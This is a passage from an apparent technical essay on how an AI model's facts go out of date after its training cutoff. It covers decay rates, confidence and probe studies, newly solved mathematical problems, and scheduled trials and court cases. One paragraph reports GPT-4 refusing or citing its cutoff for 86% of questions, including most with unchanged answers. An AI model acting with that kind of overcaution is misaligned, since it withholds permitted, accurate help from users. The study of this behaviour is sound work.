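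The method also ignores when a fact began. In the dataset, the 2018 answer for the date of Iceland's last volcanic eruption was 2010. The program predicted that this answer would last ten years, much longer than the time since 2018, so it kept its confidence in the answer even after a new eruption in March 2021. Counting the ten years from 2010 would have lowered that confidence before the eruption. In another case, the program predicted that the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* would change within a year, although the series had ended.

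Zhang and Choi gave the same questions to GPT-4, along with its cutoff of September 2021 and the date, May 12, 2023. It declined to answer or mentioned its cutoff for 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers were the same in 2018 and 2021. They concluded that GPT-4 was too cautious. Some of those answers may have changed after 2021, so some of the caution was justified. Still, at a rate of 0.22 per year, only about 31% of time-dependent answers would go out of date in 20 months.

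### Learning different rates from data

*Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) tests whether a language model can tell when one sentence lengthens or shortens the time that another stays relevant. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) predicts which sentences in a news story will need a factual update. For example, if an article reports that the White House is on lockdown, a model should be wary of telling someone that they can't visit now. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found that six language models represent changeable facts differently from permanent ones, so the weights may already contain some of the information needed to estimate whether a claim has been overturned.

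Pletenev and colleagues' classifier only separates stable questions from changeable ones. It scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing. When it was wrong, it was twice as likely to call a stable fact changeable as the reverse. For example, it misjudged questions about the area of Liechtenstein and the rarest element. A model that relied on it would tend to flag claims needlessly.

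*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) uses records of how long facts lasted to estimate how quickly they go out of date. It estimates these rates at three levels: the kind of fact, the setting, and the particular person or article. A blood pressure reading, for instance, goes out of date faster in intensive care than in an outpatient clinic, and faster still for an unstable patient. When there are few records for a patient, the estimate relies more on the setting, and when there are few for the setting, it relies more on the kind of fact.

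The method also lets the rate change with a fact's age. It replaces the constant-rate formula with

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time since the fact began, $\tau$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ sets the shape. If $\kappa = 1$, this is the constant-rate formula with $r = 1/\tau$. If $\kappa$ is below 1, a fact becomes less likely to lapse the longer it lasts, and if $\kappa$ is above 1, it becomes more likely to.

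Karhade found values between 0.17 and 0.35 for six groups of facts drawn from the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. In simulated patient records, nine of ten groups had values below 1. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, at 1.48, because doctors give them in courses with a planned end.

A fact's age can greatly affect its chance of lapsing. With $\tau$ at ten years and $\kappa$ at 0.5, a new fact has a 27% chance of lapsing in its first year, while a fact that has lasted ten years has a 5% chance of lapsing in the next year.

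The Wikipedia figures count changes in wording as well as changes in fact. The opening sentences of articles lasted a median of 43 days, but the facts about Einstein or the speed of light surely last longer. The low values of $\kappa$ may also come from mixing fast-changing facts with permanent ones. The fast-changing facts drop out first, so the group's rate of change falls even if no single fact becomes safer with age. This makes little practical difference for a model. If it can't classify a fact as one kind or the other, a long history is still a good sign, unless the fact has a scheduled end.

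Karhade also tested whether the rates help a program find current facts in a simulated database. Using a single rate for everything scored 0.015, compared with 0.274 for ignoring time altogether, because it pushed permanent facts down the list for being old. The full set of learned rates scored 0.260, so on this measure it recovered most of the loss but did no better than ignoring time. The simulation included both permanent and short-lived facts by design, so a single rate was bound to do badly. But a language model's claims are just as mixed, and applying SituatedQA's rate of 0.22 to all of them would wrongly lower confidence in permanent facts such as the date of the Battle of Hastings.

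### Rates for different kinds of claim

The table below gives starting values for a model to use once it has identified the kind of claim. The rates for search questions and medical reviews come from counts of answers that changed. The rates for mathematics, science and fast-moving research come from *ANML* (2026), a machine-learning framework that gives older contributions less weight. These rates appear to be assumptions rather than measurements, and they describe how quickly knowledge loses relevance, which can happen while a claim is still true. The rates for the fastest-changing classes describe web content, which often changes more than the answer to a question does.

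The 13-month column uses the constant-rate formula, except that the figure for factual questions in general assumes that 82 to 90% of them never change. For anything with a scheduled date, the model should go by that date rather than the rate.

| Kind of claim | Rate per year | Chance of lapsing in 13 months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events and definitions | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | "Timeless" class in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* |
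| Proved mathematics | 0.001 | 0.1% | Assumption in *ANML* |
| Established science | 0.01 | 1% | Assumption in *ANML* |
| Factual questions in general | 0.02–0.06 at first | 2–5% | SituatedQA rate, with 10–18% of questions changeable as in Pletenev and colleagues |
| Conclusions of medical reviews | 0.09–0.15 | 9–15% | Shojania and colleagues; an upper estimate for reversals |
| Findings in fast-moving research | 0.1 or more | 10% or more | Assumption in *ANML* |
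| Search questions with changeable answers | 0.22–0.31 | 21–28% | Answers from 2018 and 2021 in Zhang and Choi |
| Holder of an elected office | Low between elections | Depends on the election date | Formula for scheduled events |
| Company and policy details | About 1–20 | 66% to nearly 100% | Change over "weeks to months" in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* |
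| News, prices, scores and weather | Tens or more | Nearly 100% | Change within days, hours or minutes in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* |

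## Whether a model's own confidence reveals a stale answer

A model that flags only the answers it is unsure of will miss many stale ones. This rule is easier to apply than an overturning rate, which requires the model to identify the kind of claim and estimate the gap. It also takes almost no extra computation, because a model already calculates a probability for every word it produces.

### Why an outdated fact can look certain

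A common measure of a model's uncertainty is entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words $w$:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w).$$

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and high when many words are about equally likely.

By September 2022, people had been calling Tom Wolf the governor of Pennsylvania for more than seven years. A model with that training cutoff should therefore give "Wolf" a high probability when asked who the governor is. Its weights didn't change when Josh Shapiro replaced him, so it would have been equally confident in that answer the day before the handover and the day after.

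So a model's confidence can't reflect a change that happens after the training cutoff. Low confidence could still be a useful warning if models already have lower confidence at the cutoff in the facts that will later change.

Elbadry and colleagues tested this on six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They used 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026, and took the correct answers from Wikidata as it stood in April 2026. The table shows their five categories of answer, with examples and counts for Llama 2.

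| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Example | Llama 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | No | Bank of England, 2014: Carney (correct) | 279 |
| Anachronism: names a past holder | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) | 130 |
| Stale recall: names someone who left before the cutoff | Yes | Coach of PSG, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) | 190 |
| Obsolete current: names the holder at the cutoff | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) | 165 |
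| Confabulation: names nobody who held the post | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) | 864 |

"Obsolete current" is the clearest kind of stale answer, but the detailed entropy figures cover stale recall, where the answer was already out of date at the training cutoff. Average entropy was 1.12 for stable correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation, so the models were somewhat less sure of outdated names than of correct ones.

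The entropies of stale-recall and correct answers overlapped considerably, though. About 31% of the stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A rule that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, while flagging a random fifth of all answers would have missed 80%.

Confidence may be even less useful for answers that were right at the cutoff. If a coach left before the cutoff, the training data probably includes a successor's name too, which can lower the model's confidence. If the coach left afterwards, the data has no successor's name to produce that effect.

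### A probe trained on changed facts

As a model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple program that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with a high total counting as "yes". Researchers fit the weights to examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. If it works, the activations contain information related to the label, whether or not the model uses that information.

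Elbadry and colleagues trained probes on activations from the start of the model's answer to tell facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. No fact appeared in both the training and test questions. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

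A probe could do well on this test just by using the year in the question, because a fact is far more likely to count as changed in a question about 2026 than in one about 2012. To limit this, the researchers also trained and tested probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average.

| Model | Cutoff | Probe, all years | Probe, later years only | Entropy, later years only |
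|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Entropy averaged 0.53 across the six models, and other methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, which is also close to chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question ten times, scored 0.54. If the model gives the same outdated name every time, the answers don't differ, so the method counts them as reliable. A probe called SAPLMA, which predicts whether a statement is true, scored 0.53. When the researchers trained a probe of the same design on changed facts instead,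 it scored 0.82.

Confidence may still help identify wrong answers despite the near-chance scores, because the task was to separate changed facts from unchanged ones, and the models did badly on both. For all six models, the largest group of answers was wrong answers about unchanged facts, which the five categories leave out. Llama 2 gave 1,611 of these. Across the six models, about 72% of the answers about changed facts were confabulations. Entropy probably failed to separate the groups because both contained many guesses. Questions that a model can answer well would be a fairer test of confidence and more relevant to stale answers.

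### What the probe could be reading

A model can't have stored an event that happened after its training. If a probe gives a high score to the question about Pennsylvania's governor, it must be detecting something that was already in the model at the cutoff and that tends to correlate with later change.

Elbadry and colleagues rule out the simple explanation that the probe detects when a model names a former holder. Anachronisms and stale recall both name former holders, but in all six models the probe gave anachronisms negative scores on average and stale recall positive ones.

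The control for years is only partial. Every remaining question is about a year past the model's cutoff, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that. But for Llama 2, the remaining questions still run from at least 2024 to 2026, and a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. The three models with June 2024 cutoffs have at most two years of questions left, and their probes have the lowest scores. However, these models also have only about 260 changed facts each, compared with more than 1,200 for Llama 2, which could also explain the lower scores.

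The probe may also be detecting how long people usually stay in a post. Splitting the questions by fact doesn't prevent this, because all four kinds of post can appear in both the training and test questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the questions are about coaches, 70% of whom have changed, and half are about owners, 10% of whom have changed. A rule that gives all coaches the same score and all owners a lower one would have an AUROC of 0.81.

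The controls don't rule out the age of a tenure either. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in memory* that activations can show how recently a model learned something. They trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, about people whose real names were replaced with made-up ones. A probe could then tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, and the model's confidence did not fully explain this. After thirty more passes through all six sets mixed together, the accuracy fell to about 63%. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order in which a model reads documents is a poor guide to when people wrote them. But the amount of training on a set also affected its activations, so a probe might be detecting how much text there was about a person. There is usually less about somebody who has just taken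 a job.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that comparing models rules out explanations based on the question alone. They asked two models identical questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, and scored each model's activations with its own probe. In all twelve pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. This was true even for Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart.

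This is good evidence that the scores depend on the model, but it doesn't show what the probes detect. Each probe learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, so two probes could disagree about the same question because they had learned different rules about years and posts. One probe might also give higher scores to everything. It would help to repeat the comparison on facts that had not changed between the two cutoffs, where the earlier model should have no such advantage.

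The paper also describes its probe as independent of correctness and uncertainty. Removing both directions from the activations and retraining the probe changed its AUROC by no more than 0.001. But the same procedure also found almost no overlap between correctness and uncertainty, even though those two scores clearly correlate (between −0.13 and −0.40). Activations contain thousands of numbers, so a retrained probe can often find the same information elsewhere in them. The test therefore shows that the probe doesn't need the uncertainty direction, which is weaker than the paper's claim that uncertainty-based methods cannot detect change.

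Elbadry and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They calculated the average difference in activations between stale-recall answers and stable correct answers. Removing this difference from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers, and strengthening it lowered the score of the outdated name. They conclude that the difference reflects competition between possible holders of a role rather than staleness itself. That seems plausible, because a model trained on text about many coaches of one team has several names available and also good evidence that the coach will change again.

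### Changeable facts and changed facts

It is easier to explain how a model could recognise a changeable fact, since that requires no knowledge of later events. Fierro and colleagues studied this in 2024 with 35 kinds of fact and six 7-billion-parameter models. They compared changeable facts, such as an athlete's current team, with permanent facts that have one answer, such as where a person was born, and permanent facts that have several, such as which countries border France. They included permanent facts with several answers because a changeable fact also has several answers over the years, and that alone could make a model unsure.

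Llama 2 gave the first word of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for permanent facts with one answer, 0.41 for permanent facts with several, and 0.28 for changeable facts. For its chat version, which is closer to what people use, the averages were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.79. The chat version was almost as confident about changeable facts as about permanent ones, although its answers about changeable facts were much less accurate. A confidence threshold that flagged most of the changeable facts would also flag many permanent ones.

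The activations separated the two groups better. Fierro and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of fact, and the probes classified other kinds as changeable or permanent with a typical accuracy of about 85%. A program given only the wording of the questions got 60 to 64%, and differences in how well known the subjects were did not explain the result. This makes it more likely that Elbadry and colleagues' probes rely partly on the kind of post.

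*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the confidence measurements on newer models, but not the probe. Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters were again less confident about changeable facts. The largest model's confidence was 0.77 for these and 0.87 for permanent facts with one answer. On another dataset, four older models were slightly *more* confident about changeable facts. That dataset identifies changeable facts by counting Wikipedia edits, and more than half of the facts it labels changeable had only two edits, so many may never have changed.

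Pletenev and colleagues compared models' uncertainty with whether the answer could change on 400 questions and found only mild correlations. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.27 with the two measures of uncertainty. The link seemed slightly stronger in larger models. Asking a model outright whether the answer could change identified changeable answers better than either measure.

Probes did much worse in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on cases where a model prefers an outdated holder even though it can recall the newer one. Their AUROCs on unseen subjects ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. For Llama 3.1 8B the AUROC was 0.60, while Elbadry and colleagues' probe scored 0.93 on the chat version of the same model. The tasks differ in that Hossain and colleagues' questions named no year, their probes read the activations before the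 answer began, and only 2 to 7% of their test questions were positive cases. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a probe for one kind of outdated answer will work for another.

Adding a date to the question made the models choose the newer holder in 61 to 81% of these cases. That figure overstates how well adding a date works, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases where a date helped, and the models only had to choose between two names. When the models wrote freely, no method reliably got them to name the newer holder.

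Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for the largest models. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested what happens when a document contradicts a model's memory. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict. Larger ones did, but their answers often didn't reflect their own judgement that the fact could change. So a larger model may be better at recognising a changeable fact and still give the outdated answer.

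### Deciding what should trigger a flag

A designer shouldn't use a model's confidence as the main reason to flag an answer as possibly stale. Asking the model what it knows isn't reliable either. GPT-5 claimed not to know some FinDendro facts from the period its knowledge covered, but it got most of them right. It's better to start by asking whether the answer can change, and then apply the rate at which that kind of claim changes.

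A developer with access to the activations could add a probe, but would need labelled examples of changed facts and a new probe for each model. A useful test would compare the probe with a simple program that uses only the kind of post and the year. If the two do equally well, the simple program is preferable because it takes less work and can also be used with models whose activations are private. Elbadry and colleagues tested only four kinds of fact with clear dates, so their results are weak evidence about medical findings or open problems in mathematics.

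Even a good probe would produce many needless flags if a model used it on every question. An AUROC of about 0.88 could mean, for example, that a probe catches 80% of changed facts and wrongly flags 20% of unchanged ones. If 3% of 1,000 answers had changed, roughly the estimate for general questions over 13 months, the probe would catch 24 of the 30 stale answers and add 194 needless flags. If the model used it only on 1,000 questions with changeable answers, where about 21% of answers change in that time, it would catch 168 of 210 stale answers and add 158 needless flags. The second calculation assumes that the probe can detect whether a particular coach has left. If it mostly detects that coaches change often, it will do much worse when all the questions are about coaches.

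## Questions recorded as open and trials recorded as pending

A model can recognise without a probe that the status of an open problem or a running trial may change, but it still has to judge whether it already has. That judgment depends on how fast mathematicians and AI systems are solving open problems, and mostly on the schedule for trials and court cases.

### "Unsolved" is a claim about a date

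When a 2015 textbook calls a conjecture unsolved, it means that nobody had published a proof by 2015, which remains true after somebody finds one. Even a thousand such textbooks therefore don't contradict one reliable report of a proof in 2026, and the report settles the question. Solved conjectures also almost never become unsolved again because, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a theorem stays proven.

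Training doesn't automatically give newer text more weight than older text. Suppose the training data has 20,000 pages, written over several decades, that call a problem unsolved, and 1,000 pages from the last month before the cutoff that report a solution. A model that matched these frequencies would answer "unsolved" about 95% of the time. Real models take more account of context, but older text still has a strong influence. Hossain and colleagues found models naming a former office-holder even when they could also recall the newer one. Few people correct an old web page when somebody solves the problem it mentions, so the old pages stay online and remain available as training data for the next model.

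A model should therefore believe the newest reliable text, however many older ones contradict it. The text must be reliable because people also announce proofs that turn out to be wrong. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks a public database of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Between September 2025 and October 2026, its maintainers marked 177 problems as resolved and moved six back to unresolved. By that measure, an accepted solution is right about 97% of the time. An amateur's announcement of a proof that P = NP deserves far less trust, and the training data may contain dozens of such announcements for a famous problem.

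### What "open" has meant in practice

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs the database's website. On October 31, 2025, the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

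Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of each problem and told it to search for a solution, even though the problem's website listed it as open. It found published solutions to ten of the problems, some of them decades old, and notable partial results on ten more. Erdős and two co-authors posed one of the ten solved problems, number 1043, in 1958, and Christian Pommerenke solved it in 1961. His solution is a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work is in an earlier paper in German. The published review of the 1961 paper didn't mention the solution. A 1984 paper solves another of the ten, number 515, without mentioning Erdős or his question, because it proves a more general result in different terminology.

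"Problem 1043 is open" was already false when people wrote it on the site, whereas "the Riemann hypothesis is unproved" was true until 2026. The claim about problem 1043 still counts as overturned because it was the best view available to most mathematicians. A recent training cutoff gives less protection against this kind of error, since a model asked about the problem on the day its training ended could still give the wrong status.

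A model may even have learned the solution without connecting it to the question. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that they had wondered about for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without recognising its source, though it named the paper in a fresh conversation.

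*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a collection of 12,151 research problems, handles the uncertainty more carefully by storing each problem's status with the date on which its source gave that status. Yao, Wang and Zhang warn that they haven't checked these labels themselves. They call 51% of the problems open and 46% "unassessed", mostly because those came from lists that don't give a current status. When they reviewed an early version of their benchmark, they kept 26 problems as open but had to reclassify four others that somebody had solved in 2026. If specialists watching for solutions fall behind this quickly, a model used a year after training will fall further behind.

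### How fast the Erdős problems are closing

The count closest to December 2026 is from October 17, when Willems's tracker listed 645 of 1,221 problems as unresolved. The number of unresolved problems has barely changed because people kept adding new ones.

| Date | Problems listed | Not solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 430 | escabeche |
| October 31, 2025 | 1,105 | 685 | Bubeck and colleagues |
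| About September 2026 | 1,217 | 652 | Epoch AI |
| October 17, 2026 | 1,221 | 645 | Willems |

The first row comes from escabeche's (2024) forum post in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, and the third from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Sources can also differ in what they count as open. Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the database has several statuses that are neither plainly open nor plainly solved. For instance, "falsifiable" is for an unsolved problem that a single counterexample could settle, and "independent" is for one that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. The October 2026 count could be anywhere from 593 to 645, depending on which statuses are included.

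Because the list keeps growing, the closing rate has to come from individual problems that changed status. Willems counts 143 that the maintainers marked as resolved between the start of November 2025 and October 17, 2026, or 0.96 years. With 685 open problems at the start, the constant-rate formula gives

$$r = -\frac{\ln(1 - 143/685)}{0.96} \approx 0.24 \text{ per year}.$$

A few of the 143 may have joined the list after October 2025, which would make this figure slightly too high. Dividing instead by the average number of unresolved problems during the period gives 0.22. Either way, a problem that was open at a model's cutoff had about an 11% chance of closing within six months.

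The tracker starts in September 2025, so earlier years need a rougher method. The April 2024 count is little help because the list nearly doubled over the next eighteen months, and many of the added problems already had solutions. On the October 2025 list, 38% of the problems had been solved at some point since Erdős posed them. If the average problem was about 50 years old by then, the rate was about 0.01 per year. Erdős died in 1996, so nearly all of the problems were at least 29 years old, and if all were exactly that old, the rate would have been 0.016. The recent rate is therefore at least fourteen times the historical rate, and probably more than twenty times.

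Not all of that increase is new mathematics. The 143 include solutions found in old papers, and the database attracted people to problems nobody had thought about for years. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, with solutions that slightly modified well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

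For a model's purposes, it matters little whether a new proof or an old paper closed a problem, because calling the problem open is wrong either way.

### Three problems in complexity theory

Some text that describes famous problems as open may have become outdated in the autumn of 2026. In 1979, Leslie Valiant asked whether two classes of polynomial families, VP and VNP, are the same, which is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. VP contains the families that a computer can evaluate with relatively few additions and multiplications. VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent, a sum that looks much like the determinant of a matrix but seems far harder to compute. Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic posted a proof on November 23, 2026, that the classes are different. Claude had written the 70-page paper and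 about 73,000 lines of accompanying Lean code. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later.

The next day OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest number $\omega$ for which a computer can multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices in roughly $n^{\omega}$ steps. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps, and decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37. In October, an OpenAI method reached 9/4, or 2.25, and Shpilka (2026) explained it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper then proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. This contradicts a long-standing conjecture that the exponent was 2, as Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

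| Statement in text from June 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "VP versus VNP is open" | False since November 23 |
| "The best known exponent for matrix multiplication is about 2.37" | False since October |
| "The exponent is probably 2" | False; OpenAI proved on November 24 that it is 9/4 |
| "P versus NP is open" | Still true on December 3 |

The first and last statements are about closely related questions, but progress on one did not settle the other. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). A model would have been wrong to conclude from the VP versus VNP proof that P versus NP had probably been solved too.

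The matrix result also shows why a model shouldn't guess an answer along with the status. A model with a June cutoff could reasonably have suspected by December that somebody had settled the exponent. If it had then given the answer most experts expected, it would have told the reader that the exponent was 2. Conjectures are often disproved. Of the 475 Erdős problems that Willems lists as proved or disproved, 139, or 29%, were disproved. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to review mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among papers in which AI had contributed to the mathematics, they found 510 named open problems that the papers' authors described as fully resolved. Of these, 181, or 35%, were conjectures that turned out to be false.

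Claims about the best known result can go out of date even faster than claims that a problem is open. In early October, an OpenAI preprint proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind. A model trained that month might have learned that this was the closest anyone had come to the Riemann hypothesis. That claim was true for about six weeks, until Alpöge's proof.

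### When the pace changes

In June 2026, the long-run rate of 0.01 per year implied a 0.5% chance that a problem on the Erdős list would close by December. The rate over the latest year implied 11%. Even 11% may have been too low for the best-known problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6. The papers covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Some of the papers solve only special cases, but closing 90 of 500 problems at a rate of 0.01 per year would take about 20 years.

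The constant-rate formula also assumes that problems are solved independently, which was reasonable when mathematicians worked separately on separate problems. But when a company gave one model about 4,000 problems and published the successes together, hundreds of "open" claims became doubtful on the same day for every model with an earlier cutoff. A model can't predict the date of such a release, but it can allow for the possibility by putting less confidence in any rate based on earlier data.

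Recorded closures of the 143 Erdős problems slowed, from 90 between November and April to 53 between May and mid-October. The database may have been behind, since it recorded no changes in the first half of October and still listed five problems as unresolved despite having a Lean solution on file for each. The easier problems may also have been running out. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining non-renewably. He adds that new questions are easy to pose, but most of them wouldn't teach anyone much.

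Success rates on a fixed set of problems also depend heavily on which problems are in it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that the nine results concerned seven problems, two of which remained open because the agent had settled only a part or a variant. They also selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems that were open in August and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four systems solved none. People and AI systems have since solved some of the 68 outside that test. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, noted on October 29 that the latest training cutoff of any model it had evaluated was June 2026, before any of those solutions. None of the models could therefore have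 learned in training that those problems had been solved.

It would also be a mistake to assume that every famous problem has been solved. The Riemann hypothesis, VP versus VNP and the matrix exponent are memorable because somebody solved them, and a list of famous problems that stayed open through 2026 would be much longer. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems were only 9% of those OpenAI posed.

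For a model with a mid-2026 cutoff and no web access, I would use only a rough estimate of the rate at which open problems are resolved. About 0.2 to 0.3 per year is a defensible starting point for a catalogued problem in mathematics, with a higher rate for problems that companies are known to be working on.

That figure shouldn't be lower for a question that has been open for a long time. Karhade's finding that facts tend to become safer with age depends on the same causes of change continuing to operate, and AI systems are a new cause.

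### Pending events have a schedule

For a trial or a court case, let $E$ be the expected end date, and let $F(d)$ be the share of similar events that finish no more than $d$ late. At time $t$ after $E$, the chance that the event is over is about

$$q = F(t - E).$$

This is the same $q$ as in the earlier formula for scheduled changes. It starts below 1 on the expected date and rises as the delay grows.

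Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, on September 9, 2026. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, or until between September 2029 and September 2030. If applying and getting a regulator's decision takes about a year, the trial results would be due between late 2028 and late 2029.

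Suppose a model with an October 2026 cutoff learned only that the trial had begun. If a patient asks about it in November 2027, "under way" is very probably still right. The trial could have stopped early because of harm or a lack of benefit, but the model doesn't need to warn that it has probably finished. By March 2030, "under way" is probably wrong, and the model should tell the patient that results were due by about the end of 2029 and that it doesn't know them.

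It may be tempting to add that the drug probably worked, since somewhat more than half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 have historically gone on to succeed. But the model has to allow for delay as well. Trials often finish late, usually because they recruit patients more slowly than planned. Suppose there is a 70% chance that results are out by March 2030, and a 60% chance that they are favourable if so. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration. The possibilities are then:

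| Situation in March 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Results out and favourable | 42% |
| Results out and unfavourable | 28% |
| No results yet | 30% |

No outcome reaches 50%, so the model would probably be wrong if it picked one. "Results were due by the end of 2029" is true in all three rows, because it describes the schedule. The model could still give the historical success rate if the patient asks about the odds, as long as it doesn't present the rate as news about this drug.

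Court cases can have much tighter schedules. On February 26, 2024, the US Supreme Court heard arguments in *Moody v. NetChoice*, about a Florida law that restricts how large social media companies moderate posts. The court normally decides each term's cases by early July. A model with a March 2024 cutoff, asked about the case that August, could therefore have been nearly certain that the court had decided it.

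The model couldn't have worked out the decision even by choosing the more likely winner, because on July 1 the court sent the case back to the lower court for a fuller analysis without finally deciding whether the law was constitutional. The case was no longer pending before the Supreme Court, but the question most readers cared about was still open. The court also doesn't always keep to its schedule. In June 2025, it ordered a second round of arguments in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about the state's congressional districts, instead of deciding it that term.

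A model that has learned several expected dates for the same event should use the most recently announced one, since organisers revise their dates as delays build up. If it has learned none, it can estimate from the usual length of that kind of event, with a wider margin.

### What models actually answer

No published study seems to have tested what models say about an "open" problem that has been solved or an "ongoing" trial that has finished. Elbadry and colleagues and Qian and colleagues tested outdated knowledge of office-holders, share prices and economic statistics, where the training text rarely mentions that an answer is expected. It isn't safe to assume that models do better when the text does mention it.

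The closest evidence is about solving problems. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 problems that had been open at the start of 2026 and had since been solved. Without access to published work, the agents solved at most seven. With live web access, the best solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. So an agent that tries to solve a problem itself usually won't find out whether it has already been solved, and its failure to find a proof is very weak evidence that none exists. Searching works much better, although these agents were looking for a proof to submit, and nobody asked them whether the problem was still open.

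## Findings later revised in medicine and law

Doctors and judges also revise conclusions that once looked settled. Some medical organisations answer the same question several times over the years, so researchers can check which answer a model gives.

### Medical reviews with a changed verdict

Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them as new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduces MedRevQA, a dataset built from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Two annotators, one a physician, checked a random sample of 100 and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

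One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011, the reviewers concluded that it would take large, well-designed trials to find out, so the verdict was "not enough information". The verdict changed to "supported" in 2019, when they concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and doctors have to weigh it against bacterial resistance.

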